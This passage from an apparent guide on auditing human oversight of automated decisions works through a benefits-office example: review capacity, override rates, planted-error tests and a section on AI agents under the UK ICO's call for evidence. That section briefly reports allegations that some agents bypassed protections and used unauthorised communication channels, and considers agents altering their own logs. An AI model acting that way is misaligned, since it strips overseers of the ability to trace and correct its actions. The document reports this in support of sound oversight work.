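| 6. Interview reviewers about pressure and penalties | Managers punish or routinely reverse overrides | Reviewers report no pressure |

A finding in the middle column lets the auditor conclude that the reviewers do not control the decisions as a group, but no single step can establish that they do. The office may still want to complete the remaining steps after a bad result, because they help explain it.

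For the first step, the organisation can use a template that Gaube and colleagues developed from a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. The organisation describes the task, the AI system and the people who use it. It then describes who oversees them, with what authority and tools, and how these overseers monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene. It does this separately for the people who check individual outputs, those who follow the system's performance over time, and those who enforce the rules. When the researchers tried the template on a hiring process, they found that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. A completed template is evidence only of how the oversight is designed.

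The auditor has to confirm that the decision requires the whole file, not just a summary, before ending the inquiry on the basis of a capacity calculation.

An audit should examine review times and overrides in the same step because neither means much alone. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases, which the EDPS says raises doubts about how independent their judgement was. But high agreement can also mean that the system is usually right. The figure would be much more worrying if the officers had spent ten seconds on each case than if they had spent half an hour.

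Interviews come last so that the auditor can ask about specific patterns, such as a reviewer who stopped overriding in March. They should be confidential, and the reviewers' managers should not conduct them. Useful questions include what happened after the last override and whether anyone has ever had to justify an approval. According to the EDPS, some local managers in the Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An auditor who hears of such a prohibition has to return to the first step, because the reviewers lack the authority in practice that they have formally.

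### When the measures disagree

If reviewers spend a long time on each file, say eight minutes, but catch only a fifth of the planted errors, their caseload is probably not the main problem. Freeze probes can help show whether they need training in the rules or are not taking in what they read.

When the system is rarely wrong, as in the neighbouring office, attentive reviewers seldom override it but still detect planted errors well. An auditor who finds this pattern should not ask for more overrides. If the reviews are also very short, the planted errors may be too easy, and the auditor should put the next batch on later pages of the files.

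Many overrides can make reviewers look independent even when they detect few errors. Suppose the benefits office's reviewers rejected 2,400 recommendations a month, of which 240 were wrong. They would miss the other 960 errors and overturn 2,160 correct recommendations, making 3,120 wrong decisions. Approving every recommendation would produce 1,200. The auditor should ask whether the reviewers distrust the system or have a quota to fill.

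Interviews are especially important when reviewers show good understanding but poor detection. If reviewers can explain why a recommendation is wrong but still approve it, more training is unlikely to help. They may have learned that their overrides are returned to them with extra paperwork.

When the measures conflict, a well-made detection test usually deserves more weight than review times or reviewers' own accounts, because it shows what reviewers do when the system is wrong. But if the law requires a reviewer to consider the whole file, good detection cannot make up for spending too little time to read it.

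### A verdict on the benefits office

Suppose the auditor finds that the office's reviewers can open every document, that their overrides stand, and that no letter goes out before they click. The review still fails on capacity, because reading every file would take 175% of the available time. The logs show that reviewers close at least half of the files within 40 seconds, and they catch 15% of the wrong recommendations.

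The auditor needs a threshold to judge that 15% against. In 2025 the EDPS said that standardised frameworks and metrics for the performance of human oversight were urgently needed. In March 2026 Gaube and colleagues still described compliance criteria as difficult to put into practice. The auditor should check whether a technical standard for the system sets a figure, and otherwise use the threshold the office wrote down before the test. Almost any defensible threshold would be above 15%.

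The reviewers therefore have formal authority but do not exercise meaningful human control over most of the decisions. A court would have to decide whether the refusals are solely automated. The office could still argue that many claims depend on a single simple question, but it would have to show which ones.

It can hire enough reviewers to read every file in full, or have the present staff read only some of them in full. The 12 reviewers have 1,440 hours a month between them. At 6.3 minutes a file, they can read about 13,700 of the 24,000 files. Reading all of them would take 2,520 hours a month, which requires 21 reviewers.

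The comparison uses the more sensitive case calculated earlier, in which reviewers who read the whole file catch 70% of errors and wrongly overturn 150 of the 22,800 right recommendations. It also depends on three assumptions: half of the recommendations are refusals, errors are equally common in both halves, and nobody reviews the files left out. The table rounds the results to the nearest ten.

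| Arrangement | Reviewers | Files read in full | Wrong decisions a month | Of these, wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | 12 | Few, if any | 1,080 | 540 |
| Hire and read everything | 21 | 24,000 | 510 | 260 |
| Select files at random | 12 | 13,700 | 810 | 400 |
| Select all refusals | 12 | 12,000 | 860 | 180 |

Random selection would prevent about 270 wrong decisions a month without new staff. Hiring nine people would prevent another 300, or about 33 for each new reviewer. Selecting the refusals for review leaves the fewest wrong refusals, partly because no reviewer can mistakenly refuse a claim that the system would have paid. But wrong payments rise from 540 to about 680, and claimants may later have to pay that money back.

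These staffing figures are minimums because they include time for reading, but not for thinking or telephone calls. At the planned 70% utilisation, hiring would require the 30 reviewers calculated earlier, and the present staff could read only 9,600 files. The organisation should try either remedy with a few reviewers first, because the 70% detection rate may fall within a month of ordinary work.

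### People whose files are not selected

With 13,700 files selected, about 10,300 people a month would get a decision that no person had considered. Keeping a reviewer to click "approve" on their files would not change that.

In the EU, the office would need legislation that allows it to decide these claims automatically. It would need this for payments as well as refusals, because granting a benefit also has legal effects. In the UK, it would have to meet the conditions described earlier. In both places, it should tell these claimants plainly that a system decided their claim and give them an easy way to reach a person who can change the decision.

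How the office selects files for review also affects which errors it finds. The EDPS warns that errors affecting people outside a sample may go unnoticed, especially if the system performs worse for their group. It recommends using samples that represent different groups, checking high-risk and low-confidence cases more closely, being open about the method, and using the findings to correct the system. Because the system can be confident and wrong, the office should also set aside time to review some files chosen at random. With 1,000 such files a month, it could expect about 50 wrong recommendations, enough for a rough check on the files it leaves to the system.

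### How an audit can mislead

An office that learns its override rate is too low may set a target, but this can lead to more wrong decisions. If the benefits office chose 5%, the share of recommendations that are wrong, and reviewers reached it only by objecting more readily, they would make about 1,350 wrong decisions a month instead of 1,080, as calculated earlier. A target for speed does more direct harm. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data between 2016 and 2019 and sent debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

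A high average detection rate can hide a team that misses most errors. Suppose the office later reports a detection rate of 60%, and its reviewers work in three equal teams. Two teams might each catch 80% of errors and the third only 20%. The third team would then let through 320 of its 400 wrong recommendations a month, four times as many as either of the others. A test with 100 planted errors gives each team about 33, which is enough to reveal a gap this large. The office should also break the results down by type of claim, since a whole office can do well on missed appointments and badly on foreign medical certificates.

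Testing soon after a system's launch can also give too favourable a result. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that people came to rely more over time on tools that gave direct answers. This reliance made them worse at noticing the tools' later mistakes, even obvious ones. He recommends testing whether users detect failures after repeated exposure. The benefits office could run the same detection test in the first month and again after a year.

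The audit can add to the reviewers' workload. If they did the blind re-review of 2,000 approvals themselves, it would take 37 of their 240 working days that month, or 15% of their time. That would worsen the shortage found in the audit, so the office should do the re-review rarely or bring in other staff for it.

Detailed logs also raise questions of employment and data-protection law. A record of every document, scroll and pause shows a reviewer's workday minute by minute, and it is personal data. Before logging starts, the office should settle who may see the logs, how long it will keep them and whether managers may use them for discipline. Depending on the country, it may also have to consult staff representatives. If software ranked reviewers by detection rate and the office dismissed the lowest-ranked without properly examining their cases, those reviewers could make much the same complaint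 as Uber's drivers.

An audit can also blame the wrong person. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time, but also that Uber's design did too little to keep her attentive. The EDPS recommends examining the whole arrangement for causes, including its tools, alerts and procedures, instead of asking only why the person failed to act.

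In the benefits office, a wrong refusal carries the name of a reviewer who had 3.6 minutes to do reading that takes 6.3 minutes. The managers who set the caseload are responsible for that shortage of time. The reviewer may still be accountable for using only 40 seconds of those 3.6 minutes, unless managers praised fast work or the interviews show some other pressure.

### Auditing the work of AI agents

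AI agents make the first step of an audit harder, because many small choices can determine the outcome before a reviewer sees anything. On 8 October 2026, the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents, asking how organisations deal with six problems, including security, transparency and automated decisions, and what guidance they want. *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (National Law Review, 2026) counts 45 questions, while *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts 30.

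According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO currently expects organisations to assess human involvement across the whole workflow, and a person's input at one point in a chain of machine decisions is not necessarily meaningful. The ICO also recommends that reviewers have authority and training, and that they weigh the factors behind the output.

Suppose the benefits office's agent decides at step 4 not to request a hospital letter, and a reviewer approves the refusal of benefits at step 30. The reviewer may read the whole file carefully and find nothing wrong, because the letter is not in it. An auditor should therefore list the steps that can change the outcome and check whether a person can see and reverse each of them. Planted errors should include an omission of this kind.

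The ICO also expects organisations to be able to reconstruct what an agent did, and Rijo lists tamper-evident logs among the topics the ICO asks about. If an agent could alter its own log, an auditor could not rely on any measure calculated from it. TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) reports that the ICO has made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents. According to Legal 500, those enquiries followed allegations that some agents had bypassed protections and used unauthorised communication channels.

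Malcolm (2026) reports in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that the call closed on 20 November and that guidance is due in spring 2027. Even with guidance, step-by-step review may not be practical. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents, which may need limits built in before use.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

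If Ben Green is right to doubt that people can do what oversight policies ask of them, such a policy can make a flawed system look acceptable without making it safe. An agency may then adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to fix or reject, and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

The benefits office would still make 510 wrong decisions a month with 21 reviewers reading every file. If the supplier reduced the error rate from 5% to 1%, the office would make 240 with no reviewers. An office that sees its reviewers as the solution has less reason to demand that improvement.

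The EDPS largely agrees with Green. It warns that using people as the only final safeguard can legitimise defective systems, and it wants public evaluation and approval before deployment. It also says that systems which violate fundamental rights should be banned, since a reviewer cannot repair them case by case. But it keeps human oversight as one protection among several. That seems right for the benefits office, where the present reviewers, despite their failings, prevent 120 more wrong decisions a month than they cause, so dismissing them before something better is in place would lead to more wrong decisions.

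Johann Laux, a legal scholar whose proposal the EDPS describes, replies that institutions should be designed for distrust, on the assumption that reviewers may be biased or careless. Organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate the people who supervise it, involve several people in their decisions, and answer to the courts. They would also have to publish the results of tests of human oversight, so an office with a detection rate of 15% would find it hard to use its reviewers to reassure the public.

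Laux does not claim that this would remove the risks, and the EDPS warns that it may fail where an organisation's own norms are biased. In an EU study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, participants were no more inclined to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A second reviewer from the same office may share the first one's priorities, so at least some of the people who test the reviewers should come from outside that office.
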